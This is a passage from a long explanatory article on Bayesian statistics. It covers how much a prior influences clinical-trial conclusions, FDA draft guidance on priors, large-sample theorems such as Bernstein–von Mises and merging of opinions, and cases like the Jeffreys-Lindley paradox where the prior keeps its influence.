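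Gronau and Wagenmakers compare a sceptic, who thinks the success rate is exactly one half, with three imaginary believers. One thinks every success rate is equally likely, a cautious one expects rates slightly above one half, and an optimistic one expects rates of around 75%. The observed result was 7 times as probable under the sceptic's hypothesis as under the uniform prior, 4.96 times as probable as under the cautious prior and 26.2 times as probable as under the optimistic one. It was therefore about 5.3 times as probable under the cautious prior as under the optimistic one. Someone who initially gave these two priors equal probability should now give the cautious one a probability of 0.84.

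This shows that outsiders can score a subjective prior by how well it predicted the data. But the score is relative to those of other priors, and Gronau and Wagenmakers accept that the test needs several subjective Bayesians, or one person willing to entertain several priors. For example, the person who saw the block of ones has no reason to abandon exchangeability unless they or someone else had also put forward a hypothesis under which the order matters.

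There is also a limit to how strongly data can favor one prior over another, as the statistician Christian Robert pointed out and Gronau and Wagenmakers concede. If practitioners really were right 60% of the time, the evidence for the cautious prior over the optimistic one would level off at a factor of about 2.4 as Rosa recorded more guesses. Unlimited data would reveal the success rate exactly, and the cautious prior's density at that rate is only about 2.4 times the optimistic prior's. By contrast, the evidence against a wrong data model usually grows without limit.

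So Gelman and Hennig are right about the strict believer's own rules, but Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that other people need not follow them. Most analysts who check their priors accept the loss of coherence. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that checking and revising models is crucial to good Bayesian work, although it lies outside the theory that scientists learn only by updating the probabilities of hypotheses. Gelman and Yao call this one of the "holes" in Bayesian statistics, since analysts need to check their models but doing so destroys coherence. They still use Bayesian logic to reveal where a model goes wrong. That seems sensible for a published trial, where readers care more about whether the prior was good than about whether the analyst was consistent.

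Revising a prior has its own risk, because a prior adjusted to fit the data will naturally fit them. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree with Robert that using such a prior to analyse the same data would count the data twice.

### What the US drug regulator asks of a prior

A drug company has an interest in a favourable prior, so regulators can't leave the choice to each analyst's judgement. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which defines the prior distribution as pre-study information, although one passage also describes a well-chosen prior as an accurate summary of "the state of belief based on existing information".

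The FDA's main requests for a prior that borrows from outside the trial are:

- The company should write down the full prior in the trial's protocol, with the data and reasoning behind it.
- It should set its rules for choosing sources before it searches for them, review all the relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug may not work, and explain why it left any source out.
- It should show that the earlier patients, treatments and measurements are similar enough to the new ones, and that standard care hasn't changed too much since.
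- It should measure how strongly the prior affects the result, for example by its effective sample size (the number of patients that would carry as much information as the prior does).
- It should simulate what happens if the prior and the data conflict, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

After the trial, the company should also report any conflict. These requests address the reference-set problem. The company still has to choose a reference set, but it must do so before it knows the result and defend the choice to people with no stake in the drug.

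The FDA also expects companies to discount earlier evidence whose relevance is uncertain. If a drug worked in adults and the company used all the adult data in the prior for a trial in children, the adult data alone would typically be enough to declare success, whatever the results in children. One remedy is a *mixture prior*. Suppose the doctor with records of similar drugs puts 80% of the weight on Beta(6, 14) and 20% on the uniform prior. After 14 improvements in 20, the weight on the records falls to 28% and the estimated recovery rate is 0.63. If only six patients had improved, as the records suggested, the weight would have risen to 92%. How much the doctor borrows from the records therefore depends on the data, but the doctor still has to choose the starting 80%.

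The FDA normally wants a trial of a useless drug to succeed no more than 2.5% of the time. Its draft guidance allows companies that use an informative prior to drop this requirement and define success by a posterior probability instead. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a March 2026 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this a major break from the past. They support it because a false-positive rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug does nothing, which good evidence may already contradict. They also see a danger that companies will bring in optimistic assumptions through the prior. To address this, they want companies to state the prior clearly and readers to be able to judge how much it affected the result. They also think reviewers should examine both the prior and the data model when the data arrive,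 and may need to revise either.

That advice partly conflicts with fixing everything in advance, but a company can follow both by reporting the planned analysis first and then any revision. *bayprior* (2026), a paper on software for documenting priors, notes that the FDA's draft calls for sensitivity analyses without prescribing particular tools or diagnostics.

### Turning a prior into patients

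In *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, published in September, Oke (2026) responded to the FDA's support for Bayesian methods with a list of safety measures. Oke wants analysts to justify informative priors in detail from the research literature, not from a single expert's opinion or philosophical arguments. Oke also wants the information in a prior to be realistic when compared with actual background data, not just in the view of the available experts. The FDA is a little more permissive. It lists expert opinion among the possible sources and accepts that a formal survey of experts can sometimes help to decide how much to borrow.

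Oke also suggests translating the prior into data and adding them to the study's own. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) traces the idea to the British statistician I. J. Good, who described a "device of imaginary observations" in 1950. The doctor's Beta(6, 14) prior is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and adding 18 earlier patients, of whom five improved. The normal prior that Gelman and Yao suggested, with a standard deviation of one standard error, is equivalent to adding a second trial of the same size whose estimated effect was zero.

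Many people find it easier to argue about patients than about the parameters of a Beta distribution. One can ask where those 18 patients came from, whether they were as ill as the new ones and whether their improvement was measured in the same way. Oke wants analysts to examine this prior data as critically as the data from the study. If the 18 patients are real, the Bayesian analysis is close to pooling two studies. If they represent only a feeling that the drug won't work, a critic can fairly say that the analyst made them up.

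Finally, Oke wants Bayesian analyses to supplement conventional ones, not replace them, and to include a reference analysis without the informative prior. For the 20 patients, the doctor would report two estimated recovery rates, 0.68 from the uniform prior and 0.50 from the Beta(6, 14) prior, and would then have to persuade readers that the 18 earlier patients justify the difference.

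## How much of a posterior comes from the likelihood

The doctor's two estimates, 0.50 and 0.68, come from the same likelihood, which seems to count against Gelman's claim that most of the power of a Bayesian inference typically comes from the likelihood. With the binomial model, we can calculate how much comes from the prior and how much from the likelihood, and so find the cases where his claim holds.

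### Counting a prior in patients

If the prior is Beta(a, b) and y of n patients improve, the posterior mean is (a + y)/(a + b + n). This fraction splits into two parts:

(a + y)/(a + b + n) = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × a/(a + b) + n/(a + b + n) × y/n

Here a/(a + b) is the prior mean and y/n is the observed proportion. The posterior mean is therefore a weighted average of the two, and the weights are in the ratio of a + b to n. The prior counts for as much as a + b patients would, so statisticians call a + b its *effective sample size*. The doctor's Beta(6, 14) prior is worth 20 patients on this count. (Translating it into 18 earlier patients, as Oke's method does, takes the uniform prior as the starting point, and the uniform prior is itself worth two.)

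A sceptic might have a Beta(10, 10) prior, which also carries as much weight as 20 patients but is centred at one half. The table gives the posterior means when 70% of patients improve in trials of different sizes.

| Data | Uniform prior | Beta(10, 10) prior | Gap | Weight of the data under Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.682 | 0.600 | 0.082 | 50% |
| 140 of 200 | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.016 | 91% |
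| 1,400 of 2,000 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.002 | 99% |

The sceptic with 200 patients gets the same estimate, 0.682, as the analyst with a uniform prior and 20 patients, because 20 imaginary patients are the same share of 220 as two are of 22. Gelman's claim holds for the sceptic in the larger trials. In the trial of 20, the prior has half the weight in the sceptic's estimate, and the probability that the recovery rate is above one half falls from 0.96 with the uniform prior to 0.90 with the sceptic's.

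The gap between the estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the posterior's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The gap therefore also shrinks relative to the remaining uncertainty, but more slowly. The gap is 0.84 of a standard deviation with 20 patients, half of one with 200 and about a sixth with 2,000. The choice of prior still matters a little with 200 patients, where the estimates are 0.698 and 0.682.

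A prior can also have a large weight without moving the estimate. Suppose an enthusiast starts from Beta(14, 6), which has a mean of 0.70 and carries as much weight as 20 patients. After 14 of 20 patients improve, the posterior mean is still 0.70, but the posterior's standard deviation is 0.072, compared with 0.097 under the uniform prior, and the probability of a rate above one half rises to 0.995. Comparing only the estimates would miss this effect of the prior.

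### Kass's 49 measurements

Normal data work in the same way. In Kass's example, 49 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 average 10.2. If the prior for the true mean is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance τ², it is worth 1/τ² measurements. The posterior mean is

(49 × 10.2 + μ₀/τ²) / (49 + 1/τ²)

and the posterior variance is 1/(49 + 1/τ²). Kass assumes that τ² is much larger than 1/49 and that 49τ² is much larger than the size of μ₀. The posterior interval is then practically the same as the confidence interval, 10.2 ± 2/7. For example, a prior with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 10 is worth a hundredth of a measurement. It gives an interval from 9.912 to 10.484, against 9.914 to 10.486 for the confidence interval.

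Read literally, Kass's conditions also allow a prior centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This prior counts as only one measurement against 49 real ones, but the interval it gives runs from 9.71 to 10.28, and its centre is 1.4 standard errors too low. The prior has this much effect because it acts like a measurement at 0, about ten standard deviations from the real ones. So the analyst also has to check how far the prior's centre is from the data.

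Priors based on real evidence often count for more than this. When van Zwet and colleagues used a prior from 23,747 trials to shrink the blood-pressure estimate from 9.8 points to 6.2, they gave the data 63% of the weight and the prior 37%. Larger trials don't necessarily reduce the prior's weight, since researchers tend to run them when they expect small effects. For a single medical trial that is only just significant, the likelihood supplies most of the estimate, but the prior is still too important to ignore.

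### Stable estimation

In his 1959 London lecture, Savage described when a person can treat a prior as flat without believing that it is. He asked his audience to imagine holding a potato. You would struggle to state your prior density for its weight, and may be tempted to claim that you know nothing. But if you had to post it without weighing it, you could choose a sensible amount of postage. And if someone told you that it weighed either 146 or 147 grams, you would accept nearly even odds on the two. From such judgements you might conclude that:

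- your prior density varies by at most a few per cent within any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams;
- it is nowhere more than about 1,000 times as high as its lowest value between 100 and 300 grams.

You then weigh the potato on a balance whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram, and the reading is 174.3 grams. The likelihood is a narrow bell curve around 174.3, with less than a millionth of its area more than 5 grams away. Even if your prior density were 1,000 times higher in that outer region than near 174.3, less than 0.1% of the posterior would be there. Within 5 grams of the reading, your prior is nearly constant, so it cancels out. Your posterior is therefore very close to a normal distribution with mean 174.3 and standard deviation 1, whatever the details of your prior.

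In a 1963 paper, Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman claimed that frequently "the data so completely control your posterior opinion" that the details of the prior don't matter in practice. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) quotes this passage. Savage called the idea *precise measurement*, and the 1963 paper calls it *stable estimation*.

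The two conditions depend on the person and the potato, and they can fail. If you weighed a potato yesterday, got 170 grams, and are 99% sure that this is the same one, your prior has a sharp peak 4.3 grams below today's reading of 174.3. Two readings of one potato would rarely differ by that much, but a different potato would also rarely weigh so close to 170 grams. You end up about 98% sure that it is the same potato, and your best estimate is about 172.2 grams, more than two standard deviations below today's reading. If yesterday's reading had been close to 174.3, the estimate would hardly have moved, but you would have been entitled to a narrower posterior, as the enthusiast was.

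The sceptic's prior for the recovery rate fails the first condition in the trial of 20 patients. The likelihood is concentrated around 0.7, with a standard error of 0.10, and the Beta(10, 10) density is 38 times higher at 0.6 than at 0.8. With 200 patients, the density falls by a factor of three between one standard error below 0.7 and one above, and with 2,000 patients by a factor of 1.4. The trial would need about 100,000 patients for the density to fall by only 5%. A 5% limit is stricter than most purposes require, but it shows how far an ordinary informative prior can be from flat.

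Savage used the same approximation to recover many standard results, including those for regression and for the variance of normal data. The formulas look like the classical ones, but they describe a person's approximate posterior. But when two groups have unknown and possibly different variances, the approximation gives Fisher's answer for the difference between their means, which doesn't agree even roughly with confidence intervals. Savage also warned that the approximation may not work when the unknown quantity must be positive, or when estimating an upper limit on a danger after a perfect safety record.

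Savage disagreed with Jeffreys about what the flat prior means. Jeffreys would treat the prior for the potato's weight as exactly constant if nothing was known about it. Savage replied that nobody's actual opinion is uniform over every possible weight, and that Jeffreys was presenting a valuable approximation as an exact conclusion. Savage's version is easier to defend because it gives the analyst conditions to check before using a flat prior.

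### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Savage's argument concerns one person and one set of data. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a similar result for nearly any prior as the data accumulate. In the version that Robert and Rousseau (2018), in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, set out, it has three conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from the assumed data model, with one fixed true value of the parameter.
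- The model is *regular*. Roughly, the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameter, and every parameter value allows the same range of possible data.
- The prior density is continuous and greater than zero.

For large n, the posterior is then approximately a normal distribution. Its mean is the value that maximizes the likelihood, and its variance is 1 divided by the Fisher information from all the data. Neither depends on the prior.

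If a proportion p of n patients improves, the approximate variance is p(1 − p)/n. This table compares the theorem's 95% interval with the intervals from the two priors:

| Data | Normal approximation | Uniform prior | Beta(10, 10) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| 140 of 200 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| 1,400 of 2,000 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.72 |

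The normal approximation gives the textbook confidence interval, so the theorem also implies that in large samples frequentists and Bayesians will report nearly the same interval, and that the Bayesian's 95% intervals will contain the true value about 95% of the time. This is the strongest support for Gelman's claim, and also for his appeal to calibration, since it covers priors that nobody has checked against past frequencies.

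The third condition rules out the stubborn doctor who gives zero probability to every recovery rate above 10%. Savage's lecture includes a model that isn't regular, in which the observations are spread evenly over a range exactly 1 unit wide and the unknown is the middle of the range. If the smallest observation is 2.5 and the largest is 3.25, the middle must be between 2.75 and 3. The posterior is the prior cut off at those two points, so a nearly flat prior gives a nearly flat posterior, which doesn't become a bell curve no matter how many observations there are. The first condition requires a correct data model, which is a large assumption.

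Robert and Rousseau add that the theorem often fails when the number of parameters is infinite or grows with the number of observations. Mathematicians are still working on such cases. Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, sees a particular need for results of this type in models with very many parameters. Castillo's results mostly concern what happens as the amount of data grows without bound. Many of the arguments also work for a fixed amount of data, but the constants can be large.

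The theorem also assumes that the prior stays fixed as the data grow. A result from a mid-1990s paper by Gustafson and Wasserman appears to contradict the theorem. They found that a measure of how much a small change in the prior can alter the posterior typically increases with the sample size, in proportion to √n for a single parameter.

This happens because the change can be as narrow as one likes. Suppose an analyst takes 1% of the probability in the uniform prior and concentrates it between 0.699 and 0.701. After 14 improvements in 20, this extra 1% has grown to 4% of the posterior. After 140 in 200 it is 11%, and after 1,400 in 2,000 it is 28%. The share grows because, with more data, the likelihood favours rates near 0.7 more strongly over the others. Someone who put a spike there would need a reason, as the person with yesterday's potato had. But more data require the prior to be smooth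 on a finer scale, where a person's judgement may not be reliable.

### When two people start far apart

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962 about two people who see the same infinite series of observations but begin with different probabilities for what it will contain. The theorem doesn't require the data to be independent or either person to use a parameter.

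The theorem applies when the two people give zero probability to exactly the same events, a condition called *mutual absolute continuity*. It compares their forecasts of the entire future by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. This distance is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if they disagree completely. Under this condition, each person gives probability 1 to the distance shrinking to zero, which statisticians call the *merging of opinions*.

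The proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out in full, follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far. New observations move this ratio when the two people's predictions differ. Under the premise, the ratio settles at a limit that is neither zero nor infinite, which can happen only if their predictions become nearly the same.

Merging can fail completely without the premise. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that the figure is 60%, they will never agree about the long-run share of heads, and the distance between their distributions stays at 1.

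The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior expects heads in about 11% of tosses, and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior expects them in about 89%. The coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, of which 64.3% were heads, the sceptic gives the next toss a 0.635 probability of heads and the optimist 0.647. But the total variation distance between their beliefs, which was 0.99 at the start, is still 0.23. This means their probabilities differ by 23 points for some event, such as the long-run share of heads exceeding a certain value near 0.64. For a coin like this one the distance is roughly 5.85/√n, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

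These two ways of measuring agreement correspond to different kinds of merging. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (2026), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando contrast Blackwell and Dubins's kind with *weak merging*, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1994 and which involves only the next observation. The sceptic and the optimist nearly agree about the next toss long before they agree about the coin. Weak merging may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether the next patient will improve.

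Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also doesn't apply to the particular coin in the example. Each prior spreads its probability over all rates, so both people give zero probability to the rate being exactly 0.65, and the theorem covers only what they both consider certain. Their agreement in this case follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees only that each person expects agreement, by their own probabilities, though subjectivists sometimes cite it as a reason to think that scientists will agree in the end.

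### Moving apart before coming together

This long-run theory leaves out that the same data can at first push two analysts' estimates apart. The uniform prior and the sceptic's Beta(10, 10) both have a mean of one half, so the two analysts would give the same estimate before the trial. After 20 patients, their posterior means in the table differ by 0.082. If 70% of patients improved at every stage, the gap would peak at about 0.10 after six or seven patients and then shrink. The gap opens because the sceptic is more confident in the shared guess and moves away from it more slowly.

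Catalano and Lavenant (2025), in *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures*, prove a similar result for the *Dirichlet process*, a widely used prior for an entire unknown distribution. Its two settings are a guess at the distribution and a number expressing confidence in that guess. The opinions of two people with the same confidence start to merge from the first observation, even if their guesses differ. A finite amount of data may push their opinions further apart if their confidence differs, even if they made the same guess.

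In the long run, the gap between the two always shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Catalano and Lavenant point out that this is faster than either person can approach the truth, since the best possible rate for that is 1/√n. The table follows the same pattern: with 2,000 patients, the two estimates are 0.002 apart, and each is uncertain by about 0.010. People with different priors may therefore agree closely long before they have good reason to be confident, so their agreement is not a sign that the estimate is accurate.

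Catalano and Lavenant's proof needs no assumption about where the data come from. They note that Blackwell and Dubins assumed the data come from one of the two people's own models, which may not be true in practice. The premise about what each person rules out also fails easily for priors on whole distributions. For example, two Dirichlet processes with different confidence settings each give probability 1 to an event to which the other gives probability 0.

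Catalano and Lavenant find that, under a more flexible prior than the Dirichlet process, whether two people's opinions merge depends partly on k/n, the number of distinct values divided by the number of observations. With blood groups, k stays small and the opinions merge, but with exact measurements where every value is new, k/n stays at 1 and they do not. So even long-run agreement depends on a fairly simple model or on data whose values often repeat.

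### Data that steer their own collection

The theorems often assume a fixed plan for collecting the data. In an *adaptive* trial, earlier results influence which treatment each new patient gets, so that fewer patients get the worse one. Bayesians like such trials because they can calculate the posterior just as they would under a fixed plan. The probability of assigning a patient to a treatment depends on past data and not directly on the unknown recovery rates, so it cancels out of Bayes's rule.

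Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, prove that the prior's influence still vanishes when data are collected adaptively, provided that the data on every treatment keep accumulating and the prior is reasonably smooth. But this can be extremely slow, because under the best assignment rules the number of patients given an inferior treatment grows only with the logarithm of the trial's size. If that number were simply the natural logarithm of the trial's size (in reality it is a multiple that depends on how different the treatments are), about 7 patients out of 1,000 would get the inferior treatment, and about 14 out of a million. Against a prior worth 20 patients, the data on this treatment would have a weight of 26% in the first trial and 41% in the second, so the prior would still outweigh the data in the estimate for that treatment even after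 a million patients.

Du and colleagues also find a case in which the prior stops mattering but the intervals are still wrong. In *Thompson sampling*, a trial assigns patients to each treatment in proportion to the current probability that it is the best one. If two treatments are equally good and the trial assigns patients in batches, chance early results can shift the assignment towards one of them, and the shares don't settle at a predictable value. The Bayesian interval and the standard classical interval then become the same, but neither contains the true value as often as it should. Matching a classical interval therefore doesn't show that a Bayesian one is calibrated.

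If the true effects come from one prior and the analyst uses another that doesn't rule out any of the same values, the Bayesian intervals still become correct on average over the true prior as the trial grows.

### Measuring a prior's effective sample size

The sum a + b works because combining a Beta prior with binomial data gives another Beta distribution. Most models have no such formula, so statisticians have proposed several substitutes. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025) review the main ones in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*. One method finds the number of observations whose estimate would have the same variance as the prior, which is 1/τ² for Kass's measurements. Another starts from a very vague prior with the same mean and finds how many observations would make the posterior as concentrated as the original prior.

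These methods count every prior as adding information because they ignore whether it agrees with the data. Wang and colleagues use a measure that can be negative. Their method uses the fact that, in a one-sided test with a flat prior, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is approximately the p-value. An informative prior makes the evidence look stronger or weaker, and they measure the prior by the change in sample size that would have the same effect on the test. In one set of calculations, a prior nominally equivalent to 20 observations counted as 17 when its centre was right, 13 when the centre was off by a tenth of a standard deviation, and −79 when it was off by half a standard deviation.

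These figures depend on assuming a true value, so they are more useful for planning a trial than for interpreting its results. They also show that a prior with a small nominal size can still do harm. A sceptic and an enthusiast can both hold priors equivalent to 20 patients, but if the true recovery rate is 0.7, the sceptic's may be worse than having no prior at all.

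## Where the prior keeps its influence

Two people with very different priors for a recovery rate come to agree because every new patient adds information about that rate. In some common problems, the data add no information about the quantity being estimated, or add it far too slowly, so the prior can matter as much in a large study as in a small one. Gelman's claim about the likelihood covers only the typical case, so these exceptions don't refute it, but researchers meet them whenever they test an exact hypothesis, compare a handful of hospitals, worry about bias or fit a model with thousands of parameters.

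### Testing whether an effect is exactly zero

Suppose 100 measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0.196. That is 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the two-sided p-value is 0.05. To test whether the true mean is exactly zero, a Bayesian who follows Jeffreys gives that null hypothesis its own probability, often one half, and spreads the rest over the other possible means, for instance using a normal distribution centred at zero with standard deviation t.

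The result of the test is a Bayes factor, here the one in favour of the null hypothesis. For n measurements whose average is z standard errors from zero, it is

√(1 + nt²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nt²/(1 + nt²))

The Bayes factor in favor of the null hypothesis is 1.5 with t = 1 and 14.7 with t = 10. If the null started at a probability of one half, it ends at 0.60 with t = 1 and 0.94 with t = 10. But the estimate of the mean, assuming it isn't zero, hardly changes. Its 95% interval runs from −0.001 to 0.389 with t = 1 and from 0.000 to 0.392 with t = 10.

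The difference arises because the probability of the data under the alternative is the likelihood averaged over the prior. A prior ten times as wide has about a tenth of the density near 0.2, where the likelihood is high, and puts most of its probability on means such as 5 or −12, which could not have produced these measurements. The average is therefore about ten times lower. In estimation, the lower density cancels out because it applies equally to every plausible mean, but in a test it doesn't, because the null hypothesis has all its probability at one point. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that this can surprise people used to Bayesian estimation, where the influence of the prior usually fades.

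Narrowing the prior can switch the Bayes factor from favouring the null to favouring an effect. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (Lovric, 2025) proves that for any average more than one standard error from zero, this switch happens at exactly one width, where the Bayes factor is 1. For the 100 measurements, that width is 0.64. The prior least favourable to the null has a width of 0.17, and even then the odds against the null are only 2.1 to 1, so a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence under any of these priors.

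The default prior in popular software is a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails) with a scale of 0.707. For 50 measurements and a z-value of 2, Lovric finds that this gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1.00, while a scale of 0.6 gives 0.9 and a scale of 1 gives 1.3. The last two technically favor opposite hypotheses, but all three mean that the data are nearly uninformative. The differences are more serious in larger studies. With 5,000 measurements and a z-value of 1.96, the Bayes factor from the normal prior is 0.62 if t = 0.05 and 20.7 if t = 2.

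Increasing the sample size has the same effect as widening the prior, because n and t enter the formula only through nt². Every study in the table has a p-value of 0.05, and the prior has t = 1.

| Measurements | Average | Bayes factor for the null |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 146 |

This is the *Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*. If the p-value stays fixed while the sample grows, the Bayes factor eventually favours the null as strongly as you like, for practically any fixed prior. Lindley made the paradox famous in 1957, and *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) traces it through Jeffreys's work from 1935 onwards. It didn't embarrass Jeffreys, who thought any sensible measure of evidence must depend on the sample size as well as on the number of standard errors. His view is persuasive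 for the last row, where an average of 0.002 from a million measurements is close to what a true mean of zero would produce, and very few of the means that the prior allows would produce it.

Some statisticians answer that no effect is ever exactly zero, so nobody should test whether one is. Wagenmakers and Ly show that the conflict remains as long as the sceptic's prior is more tightly concentrated around zero than the proponent's. According to Cousins, particle physicists often do believe that their null hypotheses hold to a much finer precision than they can measure. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions another way out, which is to replace the single point with a small interval so that one prior covers everything, though the analyst must then choose the interval.

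The paradox also disappears if the prior narrows in proportion to the standard error, because nt² then stays constant. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) likewise reports a prior under which the Bayes factor doesn't depend on the sample size. A person's opinion of a drug shouldn't change with the number of patients in the trial, but such a prior could fairly describe past research, as the Cochrane prior does, because the effects that researchers study tend to be smaller in larger trials.

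Gelman is a critic of Bayes factors. Gelman and Yao calculate that widening a prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 changes the Bayes factor by a factor of about 100 but has essentially no effect on the estimates. They don't think conventional priors solve the problem. In *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) advise analysts who use such calculations to be ready to defend every detail of the prior.

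Frequentists don't have to choose t, and they all get the same p-value from the same 100 measurements. But a fixed cut-off of 0.05 treats all four rows of the table alike. Lindley's argument implies that the cut-off should be lower in larger studies. To decide how much lower, a frequentist has to choose which effects are worth detecting, and that choice resembles the choice of t.

### When a predictor separates the outcomes

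Logistic regression sets the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome equal to a weighted sum of predictors. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) gives the example of a study in which everyone with an infection is over 25 and everyone without it is under 25. Age then splits the outcomes perfectly, which statisticians call *separation*.

Suppose there are ten people in each age group, and a simplified model gives the older group log odds of b and the younger group −b. The likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ)²⁰, which is 0.08 at b = 2, 0.87 at b = 5 and 0.999 at b = 10. It approaches 1 as b increases but never reaches it, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Taken literally, this estimate would make infection certain for everyone over 25, which data on 20 people can't establish. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) treats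 separation as a sign that the data contain little information in one direction.

A flat prior gives no valid posterior, for the same reason that the uniform prior on the log odds would have failed if all 20 patients had recovered. With a normal prior centred at zero, the posterior mean of b is 4.0 if the prior's standard deviation is 2.5, 10.3 if it is 10, and 82 if it is 100. The likelihood rules out only small values of b, so the size of the estimate depends on the prior.

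Gelman and three colleagues recommended Cauchy priors as a default for logistic regression in 2008, partly to cope with separation. Ghosh and colleagues prove that under these priors the posterior mean of a coefficient doesn't exist if its predictor separates the outcomes on its own at the value zero, as happens with the 20 people. Whether the mean exists can therefore depend on how the analyst codes the predictor. In one of their examples, all 50 people with a characteristic have the outcome, as do 25 of the 50 people without it. If the analyst codes the characteristic as 0 or 1, the posterior mean of its coefficient doesn't exist, but with −0.5 and 0.5 it does. Ghosh and colleagues recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal.

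Dropping the predictor is a poor solution because it often removes the variable most strongly related to the outcome. Frequentists instead add a penalty to the likelihood. The best-known penalty is David Firth's, from 1993. In logistic regression, it amounts to multiplying the likelihood by Jeffreys's prior and finding the peak. For the 20 people, this gives b = 3.7, or a 98% chance of infection over the age of 25. *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood* (2023) openly uses a prior as its penalty. Firth justified his penalty by showing that it reduces bias over repeated samples, so he didn't need to believe the prior. But frequentists and Bayesians both have to add something to the likelihood here, and with so few people, what they add has a large effect on the estimate.

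### The variation between a few groups

An analyst who wants to know how much hospitals vary, but has data from only two, is relying largely on the prior for that variation. With 5,000 patients at each hospital, the averages are very precise, but they provide only one difference between hospitals, and adding patients at the same two hospitals won't change that. Suppose the difference is d, and such differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation τ. The likelihood is highest at τ = d and only about six times lower at τ = 10d. With ten independent differences of typical size d, it would be about 70 million times lower at τ = 10d.

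Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025), in *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, study a case in which this affects the conclusion about a treatment. They simulated a lymphoma trial with 280 treated patients and 140 controls, to which the analyst adds 100 control patients from outside records. The parameter τ now measures how far the log death rates of the two control groups may differ. Its prior is the positive half of a normal distribution with scale s. A small s means the analyst trusts the outside data and borrows heavily from it.

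A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors and reports how the answer changes. A *tipping-point analysis* changes one setting gradually until the conclusion changes. Ohigashi and Sugasawa started at s = 1 and reduced it in steps of 0.01. At s = 0.25, the whole 95% interval for the ratio of death rates first fell below 1, which counts as evidence that the treatment works. Someone then has to judge whether 0.25 is a plausible value for s. At a typical τ, the death rates of the two control groups can differ by up to about 40% when s = 0.25 and almost fourfold when s = 1. Lymphoma specialists can debate these differences more easily than they can debate s.

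Recalculating the posterior for all 91 values of s took 202 minutes. The likelihood is the same for every prior, so Ohigashi and Sugasawa could also reweight random draws from a single posterior by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. This took one minute and gave a tipping point of 0.26.

A frequentist who fits a model with variation between groups has the same single difference to work with. Leaving out the outside patients avoids the problem but wastes information, and pooling them with the trial's own controls assumes that τ is zero.

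### Quantities that no amount of data can reveal

Suppose the blood-pressure result of 9.8 points, with a standard error of 5, came from a study in which doctors chose who got the drug. They may have given it to healthier patients, so the study estimates the drug's effect plus an unknown bias. An analyst uses a flat prior for the effect and a prior for the bias that allows it to go either way, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The posterior standard deviation for the effect is then √(5² + 3²), or 5.8. A study with 100 times as many patients would reduce the standard error to 0.5 and the posterior standard deviation to 3.04. It can't fall below 3, however many patients take part.

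The data provide information only about the sum of the effect and the bias, so the split between them depends entirely on the prior. Statisticians call the effect *unidentified*, meaning that different values of it, paired with different biases, give the data exactly the same probability. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't apply, because it requires that enough data could distinguish any two values of the parameter.

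Ohigashi and Sugasawa discuss a model by Verde and Rosner for combining studies when some are biased and nobody can observe which. The model needs a prior for the proportion of biased studies. The default prior has a mean of about 33%, while the one Verde and Rosner used in a case study of high blood pressure and severe COVID-19 has a mean of 81%. The two priors gave different posteriors for the combined odds ratio.

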